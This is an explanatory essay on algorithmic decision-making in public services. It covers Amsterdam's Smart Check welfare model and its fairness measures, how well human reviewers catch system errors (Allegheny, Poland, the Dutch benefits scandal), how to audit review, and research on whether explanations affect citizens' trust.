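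The evidence is weaker than the conclusion, because in many of the 56 combinations of case and objection, Wang and colleagues rely on research into similar tools or on their own analysis. Companies had disclosed too little about the tools themselves. The finding supports putting the burden of proof on developers, but it does not show that the old ways of deciding are better. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) takes the less sweeping approach of treating the introduction of such a system as a policy intervention and judging it by more than the accuracy of its predictions. Under that approach, a benefits agency would have to show that claimants and taxpayers are better off with the model than they were before.

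### Officials predict too

Defenders of prediction reply that refusing a model does not end prediction. A caseworker who opens a file because something about it seems odd is also guessing from past cases, but nobody has written down what the caseworker is trying to predict, and the threshold for opening a file may change during the day. Wang and colleagues present this argument fairly. Human judgement is inconsistent, expensive and often biased, and officials can use it without stating a goal. Traditional rules are crude, agencies seldom test them, and well-organised groups can get their own category added.

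Refusing a system can also harm people. Coyle cites a model's estimate that the American prison population could be 40% smaller, with no more reoffending, if an algorithm made bail decisions, though the algorithm might also refuse bail to a higher proportion of people from minority groups. Anyone who rejects such a tool on principle has to justify detaining the people it would have released.

Other defenders compare these decisions to taking an umbrella, which requires only a forecast of rain. Wang and colleagues answer that carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather, whereas setting a higher bail can make someone more likely to reoffend. They also note that well-designed formulas simple enough to work out by hand match machine learning on a range of tasks. This is a good reason to prefer a points table to an opaque model, but it does not justify relying on a caseworker's hunch instead.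 Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. To find out whether the alternatives are worse, an agency would have to measure its officials' errors as carefully as the model's, as Amsterdam did.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for social assistance, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the application to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, reports that more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. It was supposed to send fewer people to investigators and find problems in a larger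 share of them. The city projected that it would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

The model scored each applicant on 15 facts, such as their assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. Its designers left out gender and nationality, avoided postcodes because these can reveal ethnicity, and chose a type of model whose workings people can follow. They built it from 3,400 past investigations. It predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label that the city admitted was open to interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. A score above 0.56 triggered a closer look. According to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the system, one employee would then check whether the application needed investigating, a second would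 investigate and a third would make the decision.

The city had to decide what "fair" meant before it could test for it. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants not worth investigating who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
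| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the first three measures the model was harsher to non-Dutch applicants, but on the last it was harsher to Dutch ones. When applications from one group warrant investigation more often than those from another, improving one measure usually makes another worse. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That is defensible, but it is the same kind of choice as the one between A, C and D.

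In 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications, and investigators rechecked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then measured its caseworkers the same way and found roughly the opposite pattern, with caseworkers more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

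The team corrected the model by changing how much each past case counted. Among applicants whom investigators had found worth investigating, the team gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. They did the reverse for the other applicants. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the team had not tried to protect parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, and that disparity grew after the correction.

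### What the recipients' council objected to

In late 2021 the city presented Smart Check to its Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. After further meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. According to Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council considered it discriminatory to treat someone's year of birth as a sign of possible fraud, found the use of personal data disproportionate, and objected to the city using algorithms on citizens without transparency or democratic control. By the council's figures, only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, the city would have to profile all of the nearly 1,600 applications it later ran through the model to look for about 48 fraudulent ones. The city could fairly reply that it was also looking for honest mistakes,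 which are more common than fraud.

The city dropped age and some other variables and went ahead. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. He seems to have misread the dispute. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, the constant demand for paperwork and its distrust of recipients. The city had asked them how to find suspicious applications fairly, but they doubted that it should be looking for those, and removing variables could not resolve that objection.

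Elected politicians had little more influence at this stage. City council members first heard about the project in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. One member, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city was informing the council instead of asking it to vote. Something similar may be true of Rotterdam. In a dissertation on that city's data-driven welfare services, Kersing (2026) describes "political silences" and power increasingly embedded in technology.

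### The pilot and the decision to stop

In mid-2023 the city used Smart Check on real applications. The model sent more people to investigators than before, although it was meant to send fewer, and it was hardly more likely than caseworkers to pick applications that deserved investigation. Bias also returned in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than other applicants.

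Open Research Amsterdam gives a more favorable account, in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, while the test for bias was inconclusive. The journalists' account is more detailed, but they had to rely on totals that the city calculated for them, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model also completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there were no caseworker results from the same months to compare it with. The evidence that Smart Check failed to beat the caseworkers is therefore fairly good but not conclusive. In both accounts, the city could not rule out discrimination.

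The extra investigations probably came from a threshold that was too low. More than half of the cases used to build the model were labelled investigation-worthy, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people, so the scores were probably much too high for ordinary applicants. If the scores had been true probabilities, the threshold of 0.56 would have meant that the city considered a needless investigation about 1.3 times as bad as a missed one. The city could have raised the threshold, but that would not have explained why the bias had changed direction.

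In November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city, recommended ending the project. He argued that it risked automating unequal treatment and that nobody had shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. De Koning had wanted about another year of testing. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

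Caseworkers then went back to screening applications, with the biases the city had measured in them. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". He has a point, and the city has repeatedly postponed the report it promised on human bias in the process. Van der Vliet agrees that the old process discriminates and says her group had always said so, but this does not oblige her to accept the model. The caseworkers' bias would have been a better argument for Smart Check if the pilot had shown less bias than they did, or if the city had offered to correct the caseworkers too.

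Open Research Amsterdam credits citizen participation with a crucial role in the model's development, but notes that the city council made the final decision. The recipients, who were the people most affected, said no in March 2022, and the city continued for another 20 months, until a test it had designed went badly. This timing suggests that the recipients' advice had little to do with the decision to stop. Their advice changed what went into the model, but not its objective.

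### A case in which the objective changed

Kidney patients in the United States had more success. The proposed Life Years from Transplant score would have allocated donated kidneys by how long each patient could expect to live after a transplant. It was rejected partly because of a flaw that Wang and colleagues describe. People whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to get a transplant, so the score would have discouraged patients from looking after the kidneys they had.

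The organisation that runs the American transplant system had discussed the score at public meetings, and patients were among those who objected. The rule it introduced in 2014 uses expected survival mainly to match the fifth of patients likely to live longest with the fifth of kidneys likely to last longest. For most other patients, time spent waiting counts heavily. The system thus moved from maximising years of life towards balancing that aim against waiting time. Doctors and officials also objected, so patients did not bring about the change alone, and it took years. Kidney patients also have public sympathy and specialists who know them, both of which people suspected of benefit fraud generally lack.

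### Who takes part

Amsterdam has tried several ways of consulting people about algorithms. Open Research Amsterdam's *Citizen panel* traces citizen panels to the jury. In the European Commission's version, citizens work in groups of about 12, then meet as a whole to make recommendations. For its general vision on AI, Amsterdam held ten "Socratic design dialogues" with residents and others. It also sent a 15-question online survey to 200 people, chosen at random from a panel it already ran, to reach a wider audience without taking much of their time.

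A survey can show how many people object to profiling, but respondents cannot ask the designers what would happen to C. A jury could hear from a claimant, an investigator and a statistician, and then choose between the rows of a table like the one above, without needing any mathematics beyond what the table contains. The jury's answer would not bind anyone, since the city's guidelines tell staff to explain their choices "honestly and clearly", including when a decision goes against what citizens advised.

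Every method of consulting the public leaves some people out. The Participation Council had at most 15 members to represent around 35,000 recipients, and some of them were professional advocates. An online panel excludes people who never joined or have no internet access. Participants in one Amsterdam discussion felt too old to keep up with new technology. They approved of the algorithm register but did not expect to use it. People who are ill, work irregular hours or fear the welfare office are probably the least likely to attend a meeting there. Paying participants and selecting them at random helps, but someone who is being evicted will probably still decline.

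Who takes part can also decide the result. A jury drawn from all taxpayers might well choose to recover money and start with A, while a jury of recipients might start with C, and neither would be wrong about the facts. Supporters of participation sometimes write as if "the public" had one view. It might work better for elected politicians to set the objective openly, after hearing from a body of recipients that could delay a system and force a vote. Amsterdam's council, which ceased to exist in 2024, could only advise.

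People consulted early enough may propose a different system. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find residents who are entitled to social assistance but never apply. The participants who felt too old for new technology liked an application they thought would help citizens, because people in financial trouble are less likely to ask the government for help. A search for unclaimed benefits would use much the same personal data as Smart Check, so the privacy objection would remain. But anyone it wrongly flagged would receive an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.

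## Can officials catch a system's mistakes?

A system will get some cases wrong no matter who chooses its objective. People who want an official to check every decision assume that officials can find those cases, while supporters of a fixed rule fear that officials will introduce more errors than they correct. Either view can be right, depending on the office, as simple arithmetic shows.

Let *e* be the share of cases that the system gets wrong. Let *h* be the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of the system's correct results that they replace with wrong ones. The error rate after review is then

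*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The error rate after human review includes the errors that reviewers miss and the errors they add. Suppose a system gets 500 of 10,000 cases wrong, an error rate of 5%. Reviewers who correct 40% of those mistakes remove 200. If they also wrongly change 3% of the 9,500 correct results, they add 285 mistakes, and the error rate rises to 5.85%. If they wrongly change only 1%, they add 95, and the rate falls to 3.95%.

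Review reduces errors only if *h*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*, where *e* is the share of cases the system gets wrong, and *h* and *f* are the shares of wrong and right results that officials change. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases, officials must be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong result as a right one. The ratio must exceed 4 if the system is wrong in 20% of cases, and 99 if it is wrong in 1%. An agency that buys a more accurate system may therefore need more discerning reviewers to keep review from adding errors.

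The formula counts all mistakes as equally bad. If an agency thinks wrongly stopping a payment is worse than wrongly making one, it should calculate the two separately. It may find that review helps with one kind of mistake but not the other.

### Experiments with advice

Three experiments in the Netherlands tested whether people trust an algorithm more than they should. Participants received a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some of them that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in either the first experiment (605 participants) or the second (904 participants).

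The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from software or a person. This is selective adherence, or following advice mainly when it fits what one already believes. A third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, found neither this pattern nor extra trust in the algorithm. It took place shortly after the country's childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials unusually alert to discrimination.

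These results are less reassuring than they look, because someone who believes a mistaken expert and a mistaken algorithm equally shows no special trust in machines but still accepts both mistakes. The experiments are good evidence about whether the source of the advice matters, but weak evidence about *h*.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger test, described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, so the researchers knew how well each had performed.

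A third of the professionals chose applicants without a model's advice. Another third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how many points each applicant gained or lost for each characteristic, including gender.

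The professionals followed the two models equally often, but not closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points better, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Without advice, they had somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, and with the generic model they discriminated against women instead. The warning and the visible point scores didn't prevent this.

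Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals suffered from algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to take good advice from software, and that they overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences. The second conclusion needs some care. People who preferred one type of applicant chose that type more often, but the effect was the same size with advice from either model as with no advice.

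The professionals also earned more if their chosen applicants had performed well, and most would have earned more by always following either model. Someone who rejected the generic model's advice out of fairness could expect to lose money. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether people can recognise discrimination, but a fairly realistic test of what they do when their employer rewards something else. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests before their own view of what was fair. A benefits officer whose manager counts recovered overpayments is in a similar position.

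Training may help people use advice more selectively. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with the general public. Participants could switch their answer after receiving advice from an AI system or a human analyst, given with high or low confidence. Members of the public switched more often than cadets in every condition, and in the main comparison neither the type of adviser nor the adviser's confidence significantly affected how often the public switched. The cadets seemed better calibrated, perhaps because of their training, but the experiment did not test the reason, and cadets differ from the public in other ways too.

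Subject experts can also be misled by a system's mistakes. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of both experienced and inexperienced radiologists fell significantly, even though they could see the mammogram themselves.

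Earlier experiments that Green reviewed support the same conclusion. Algorithmic advice could make people's predictions more accurate, but people were usually wrong about when to depart from it. They rejected good recommendations and accepted bad ones, which means a low *h* and a high *f* in the formula.

### Child-welfare screeners in Pennsylvania

The best evidence that officials can resist a wrong score comes from an accident at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers there decide whether to send a report of abuse or neglect for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a predictive model that turns hundreds of administrative records into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the model put a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or above, the software marked the report for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss it.

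A fault sometimes made the software misread the records, often returning a zero where there was a history. Workers therefore saw some scores that were too low or too high, usually by a small amount. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 reports.

The workers referred 66% of all reports marked for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those marked by mistake. They dismissed the other 43%, although each dismissal needed a supervisor's approval.

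The workers did better when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the underestimated reports they investigated led the agency to offer the family services, compared with 15% of the other reports they investigated. The workers were evidently picking out families who needed help, rather than agreeing by chance with a corrected score they had never seen. Scores that were too high made much less difference to their choices, except at the very top of the scale.

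The 43% figure does not measure *h*. De-Arteaga and colleagues call a score wrong if it differs from the model's corrected score, and even a correct score is only one reason to investigate. A worker might rightly dismiss a high-risk report because a colleague had visited the family the week before, or rightly investigate a report with a wrong score because of what the caller said. Also, no one can tell how the children fared in most of the cases that workers dismissed.

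The workers may not have noticed any errors. They could hear the caller's account and look up the same records in a separate system that was working correctly. They had time to look, and they had learned to make these decisions before the model existed. A person who forms a judgement from good information will often go against a bad score without knowing it is bad. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether staff hired after the model's introduction would do as well, because they would never have worked without it.

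The workers also took the model into account. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the reports it would have marked as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The share of investigations that ended without the family receiving services fell from 63% to 56%.

An average error rate can hide differences in which errors officials catch and whose scores they override. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention research on Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. In Kentucky, judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for White ones.

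### Poland's profiles of the unemployed

Polish job centres had much the same formal arrangement as Allegheny County but very different results. From 2014, an automated system sorted unemployed people into three profiles by their supposed employment potential. The profile determined what help they could apply for, and people in the third profile, about a third of the unemployed, got almost none. Eight of the system's 24 questions drew on existing records. A counsellor answered the other 16 after an interview and could then change the profile.

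Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* cites ministry figures showing that counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles. Many knew how, since 49.3% had done so at least once. But each change required a written justification, and the software warned counsellors that it recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff feared trouble from their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change.

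The counsellors also had little time. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, and in 2015 most took four minutes or less. Each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 people.

*Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the algorithm Poland used to profile unemployed people failed basic methodological standards. The data about unemployed people were unreliable, and the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of analysis. Poland's Supreme Audit Office judged the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In a government evaluation, 80% of local job centres wanted it changed. After the Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that the system's legal basis was inadequate, the government decided to abolish it by December 2019.

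Staff who disliked the system could resist it quietly by working around it. The form's 22 reasons why someone might struggle to find work did not include homelessness or a criminal record. For a homeless client, one counsellor would tick "too much competition" if the main problem was the lack of an address, and poor self-presentation if it was hygiene. Others made sure homeless clients ended up in the third profile whatever their score. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes such workarounds as one reason why staff who were critical of the algorithm rarely corrected it openly.

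Interviews with frontline officials elsewhere, reported in Snow's *From satisficing to artificing*, also suggest that blind obedience to algorithmic tools is unusual. Most officials combined the tools with their own judgement, some avoided them, and few simply deferred. People may describe themselves as more independent than they are, but the Polish counsellors' behaviour shows that officials who rarely override a system can still influence many of its results.

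### Why a low override rate proves nothing

A low override rate does not by itself support the claim agencies sometimes make that their system is accurate, or the claim critics make that officials are rubber-stamping its decisions. The override rate is *eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*, so offices with very different values of *e*, *h* and *f* can have the same rate. Each of the three invented offices below reviews 10,000 cases and overrides 100.

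| | Accurate system, alert reviewers | Poor system, passive reviewers | Fairly good system, random overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's errors | 100 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Errors corrected | 90 | 80 | 5 |
| Correct results spoiled | 10 | 20 | 95 |
| Errors after review | 20 | 1,940 | 590 |

Officials cannot correct more errors than the number of results they change, so the rate at which they change results becomes useful once someone has independently measured the system's errors. For example, if 5% of Polish profiles were wrong, counsellors who openly changed 0.58% of profiles corrected at most 12% of the errors that way. This limit excludes any errors they corrected by choosing a different answer on the form.

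A high override rate is just as ambiguous. Allegheny's screeners dismissed 34% of reports marked mandatory, and the evidence suggests many of those decisions were sensible. According to Green, American judges also regularly depart from algorithmic advice, but typically in ways that make things worse.

Reversals on appeal cannot fill the gap either, as the reviews of Australian care levels showed.

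### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, human review failed on a much larger scale. The tax authority, which pays childcare allowances, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or serious error. Many had to repay everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

From 2013 the authority used a predictive model to score applications for the risk of error, and not having Dutch nationality could raise the score. Officials then reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International found in 2021 that these officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

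An official in that position knows that something is supposed to be wrong with the file but not what. She cannot see that the score depends partly on nationality, so she cannot object to it. She can only search the file until she finds a problem, and in a complicated allowance most files contain one, such as a missing signature or a small contribution the parent could not prove. The authority long interpreted the law as requiring full repayment even for small failings, so a minor discrepancy could lead to a ruinous debt and appear to confirm that the model was right.

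The model was only one cause of the scandal. Many parents came under suspicion through investigations of whole childcare agencies. As with Robodebt, the worst error was in the rule, and better-informed reviewers would still have had to apply the same harsh interpretation of it.

Like the Dutch reviewers, UK officials who review requests for Universal Credit advances do not see the model's reasons for flagging a request. But the Department for Work and Pensions mixes flagged requests with random ones, so the officials have no cause to assume guilt. The Dutch reviewers knew that the model had flagged a family, which made them suspicious, but they could not test that suspicion without knowing the reasons.

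### Why some reviewers do better than others

The conflicting results become easier to reconcile if one asks what the reviewers knew and what it cost them to disagree.

| Reviewers | Information the system lacked | Cost of disagreeing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny screeners | The call, and correct versions of misread records | A supervisor's approval, for the highest scores | Dismissed 43% of reports wrongly marked as mandatory |
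| Polish counsellors | Whatever came up in a five-minute interview | A written reason, which the software recorded | Changed 0.58% of profiles |
| Hiring and lending professionals | None | Probably lower pay | Followed fair and discriminatory advice equally often |

The professionals in the European experiment had no independent way to find a mistake. By design, the models received only facts that the participants could also see, so participants could only weigh the same six facts differently. Experiments of this kind are useful for studying how people handle advice, but they leave out the main advantage an official may have over software, the ability to call the claimant or ask for a payslip.

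Extra information is not enough, though. Polish counsellors could learn that someone was homeless, which the system could not record, and still seldom changed a profile. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, argues that research has focused too much on reviewers' mental limitations. It identifies four kinds of influence on what frontline staff do: policy, organisation, professional norms and the technology itself. On this account, a counsellor who accepts a doubtful profile after four minutes may be responding reasonably to her workload and her supervisor, and teaching her about automation bias would not change much.

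Officials should be better at catching errors about the past than errors about the future, provided that they have the documents and the time. An officer who doubts that a claimant was overpaid in March can check that month's payslips, but a counsellor who doubts that a client will struggle to find work has nothing comparable to check, because the answer does not exist yet. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out a similar divide in the research. Studies of automation bias have mostly looked at diagnosis, such as reading a scan or a cockpit instrument, where there is a fact to find, while studies of algorithm aversion have mostly looked at predictions of what people will do.

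### Improving the odds

An agency can ask officials to record their own judgement before they see the system's result. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites research by Romeo and Conti, who found that the most effective measures against automation bias make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently. If an official has written "no overpayment" and the system then reports one, the official has to face the disagreement.

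Suppose that officials working alone are wrong in 10% of cases, that the system is wrong in 5%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, the officials and the system will disagree in 140, and the system will be right in 95 of those. Both will be wrong in only five. A second official with plenty of time can concentrate on the 140 disputes. If she settles 80% of them correctly, 33 errors will remain, compared with 50 for the system alone. But she has to be right in more than 68% of the disputes to improve on the system, because always siding with it would settle 68% correctly.

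The weak point of independent judgement is the assumption that the official and the system make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the same faulty tax record, they will agree on the wrong answer and nobody will look again. Independent judgement works best with independent evidence, as in Allegheny County. It also takes a lot of staff time, since the official does the whole job before the software contributes anything.

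A cheaper approach is to direct officials' attention to the cases most likely to be wrong. The EDPS suggests that a system for assessing welfare claims should alert an official when, for example, income records conflict with what the claimant declared. Such alerts would have caught some of Robodebt's errors. They cannot catch cases in which the system gives a wrong answer with high confidence, and the EDPS warns against assuming that software will hand over control whenever it meets a case it can't handle.

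Reviewers seem to prefer a targeted approach. In the workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the system's weak spots or concentrating on borderline marks. The workshops recorded how people worked and felt, not how many errors they found, so checking every answer may still have been more accurate.

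Planting known errors in the queue can test reviewers before launch and keep them alert once the system is running. Managers have to intercept these cases before anyone receives a letter. The errors should resemble real ones, and ideally be taken from past cases, because obvious errors would make reviewers look better at catching mistakes than they are. Planted errors should also be rare, because officials will become more suspicious than usual if, for example, one case in five is planted.

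Explanations are a less reliable remedy than is commonly assumed. The European professionals could see how many points an applicant lost for being a woman, and it made no difference. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. The Allegheny County software displayed only a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think listing the inputs might have exposed the fault, but might equally have persuaded workers that they no longer needed to look at the original records.

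The same risk is greater with AI-written summaries. If a summary of a 60-page file leaves out the letter about a child in hospital, nothing on the official's screen looks wrong. She would have to read the file to find the omission, and then the summary would save her no time. An agency could reasonably use summaries to help officials navigate a file, with each statement linked to its source, and still require them to read the documents on which a refusal depends.

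Finally, agencies can narrow the difference in effort between overriding a system and agreeing with it, for example by asking for written reasons in a random sample of agreements as well as for every override. Reviewers also need to know what to look for. The European professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions turned out well. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), an article on the same study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

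### Measuring review in a live service

An agency can measure *e*, *h* and *f* while officials still review every case. For a sample of cases, it can store the system's original result, the official's final decision, and the verdict of an expert who sees neither. The expert needs far more time than the official had and the power to contact the claimant, or she will repeat the official's mistakes.

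Since overrides are rare, the agency should check all of them, along with a random sample of the cases where the official agreed with the system. Suppose officials override 100 of 10,000 results, and experts find that 60 overrides corrected an error and 40 created one. The experts also check 1,000 of the 9,900 agreements and find 50 errors, which implies about 495 errors among all 9,900.

| | Result |
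|---|---|
| System's errors before review | 60 + 495 = 555 |
| *e*, the system's error rate | 5.55% |
| *h*, the share of errors corrected | 60 of 555, or 10.8% |
| *f*, the share of correct results spoiled | 40 of 9,445, or 0.4% |
| Errors after review | 495 + 40 = 535 |

Review has prevented 20 errors. If each case took 15 minutes, this required 2,500 hours, or 125 hours per error prevented. The agency might do more good by using those hours to call claimants before it refuses them. It might also find the 20 errors serious enough to justify the time, but it could only debate this once it had the figures. In practice it would need larger samples, because a few more or fewer errors among the 1,000 agreements would change the estimates considerably.

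The agency should then calculate the same rates for different groups of claimants. If officials correct half of the errors that harm citizens but only a tenth of those that harm foreign nationals, this selective adherence will not be visible in the overall rate. The comparison may require several times as many cases, because each group's sample must include enough errors to give a reliable rate.

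To find out which form of review works best, the agency could randomly assign cases to three groups of officials. One group would see the system's result first, another would record their own view first, and a third would get twice as long. Comparing final error rates would show whether the better procedure reduces errors enough to justify the extra time. The paper *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous and rigorous assessment of this kind because human oversight might otherwise make matters worse for the people affected. Such a trial would also follow Green's demand that agencies prove oversight works before they rely on it.

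Predictions are harder to audit. An expert can tell whether someone was overpaid in March, but not whether a Polish jobseeker in the third profile would have found work with more help. To test that, the agency would have to offer the help to randomly chosen people near the boundary between profiles and see how many got jobs.

Some uses of AI leave too little evidence for any audit. For *Fault Lines* (2026), Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 people involved in public services in the UK, where 95% of councils are using or exploring generative AI. Several described staff secretly pasting case notes into ChatGPT, and one reported that council traffic showed well over a thousand ChatGPT users a month. When an official bases a decision on an unapproved chatbot's advice, the file contains no AI output to compare with the decision. To make an audit possible, the council would first have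 to provide an approved tool that keeps a record, and persuade staff to use it.

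## Do citizens understand what they are told, and does it help them?

When officials miss a system's mistake, the person it harms is often the only one left who could notice it. Agencies write notices and public records partly for that person. But most research on how people respond to them has not measured whether anyone got a mistake corrected, and it is easy to confuse four outcomes.

Suppose a council's software cuts an older man's home care from ten hours a week to seven. He may understand that the software is meant to give people with similar needs similar hours, trust it enough to rely on its results, and think the process fair even though he lost hours. If the result is wrong, he may also get it changed. These outcomes don't always occur together. He could understand the software well but be too ill to appeal, or he could know nothing about it, appeal because he distrusts all computers,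 and win.

### Why more trust is a poor goal

Governments often publish information about their systems hoping to increase trust, but trust in a bad system does harm. Suppose the council's software wrongly cuts care for 100 people. A curt letter leaves 40 of them suspicious enough to appeal. A warmer letter with the same facts reassures some of them, and only 25 appeal. The warmer letter would do better in a survey, but if every appeal succeeds, 15 more people lose care they should have had. Ideally, an explanation would make people trust right results more and wrong results less, but an experiment that measures only average trust cannot show whether it does.

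*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) compared giving people access to an algorithm with explaining its decision. One scenario involved a refused visa application, where officials have little discretion, and the other a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more. Explanation had a larger effect on trust than access did, and some of the extra trust extended to the human decision-maker. The effects were not consistent across the scenarios. According to FORRT's replication database entry, *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Fang and colleagues repeated the work in 2025 and again found that explanations increased trust, but they found that access mattered too.

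*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* gives more reason for caution. It reports two experiments with a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to give people recommendations. In the first, with 717 participants, some people read about the procedure, some read the reasons for the recommendation, and others read both. Any of these explanations increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second, with 1,005 participants, tested specific instructions for getting the outcome a person wanted. The paper concludes that explanations in any form strengthen trust. If so, people may be responding partly to getting any explanation at all, and an agency with a bad system could benefit from that as easily as one with a good system.

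In a 2026 working paper, Louafi asked representative samples of adults in France, Germany and Italy to evaluate six systems each. Adding a non-technical explanation to a neutral description made people modestly more willing to leave decisions to the systems. The explanation worked mainly by improving their attitudes and less by changing their beliefs about the systems. Concerns about privacy persisted.

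### What people say they want to know

The UK government's transparency standard draws on *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), a study by the consultancy BritainThinks. BritainThinks recruited 36 people with varied backgrounds and attitudes to technology, and 32 completed the study. They spent more than five hours over three weeks on online tasks and video discussions, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Engaging with the public about algorithmic transparency in the public sector* (2021). They considered three uses of algorithms: shortlisting job applicants from video interviews, deciding where to send police officers, and checking number plates in a car park.

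At the start, hardly any participants knew that public bodies used algorithms, apart from a few who remembered the 2020 exam grades. After hearing some examples, they wanted to know almost everything. They became more selective once they thought about when they would read it, and most expected to look only if they had a problem. They settled on giving people affected by an algorithm a short account up front and making everything else available to anyone who wants it.

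The participants also ranked nine kinds of information. A first place earned nine points and a last place one.

| Information | Average points | Where participants wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| How the algorithm works | 7.21 | Up front |
| Why the agency uses it | 7.18 | Up front |
| Risks | 5.82 | Available on request |
| Who is affected | 5.70 | Available on request |
| Data | 5.12 | Available on request |
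| Whom to contact | 4.42 | Up front |
| Who is responsible for it | 3.88 | Available on request |
| Technical details | 3.52 | Available on request |
| Companies and contracts | 2.15 | Available on request |

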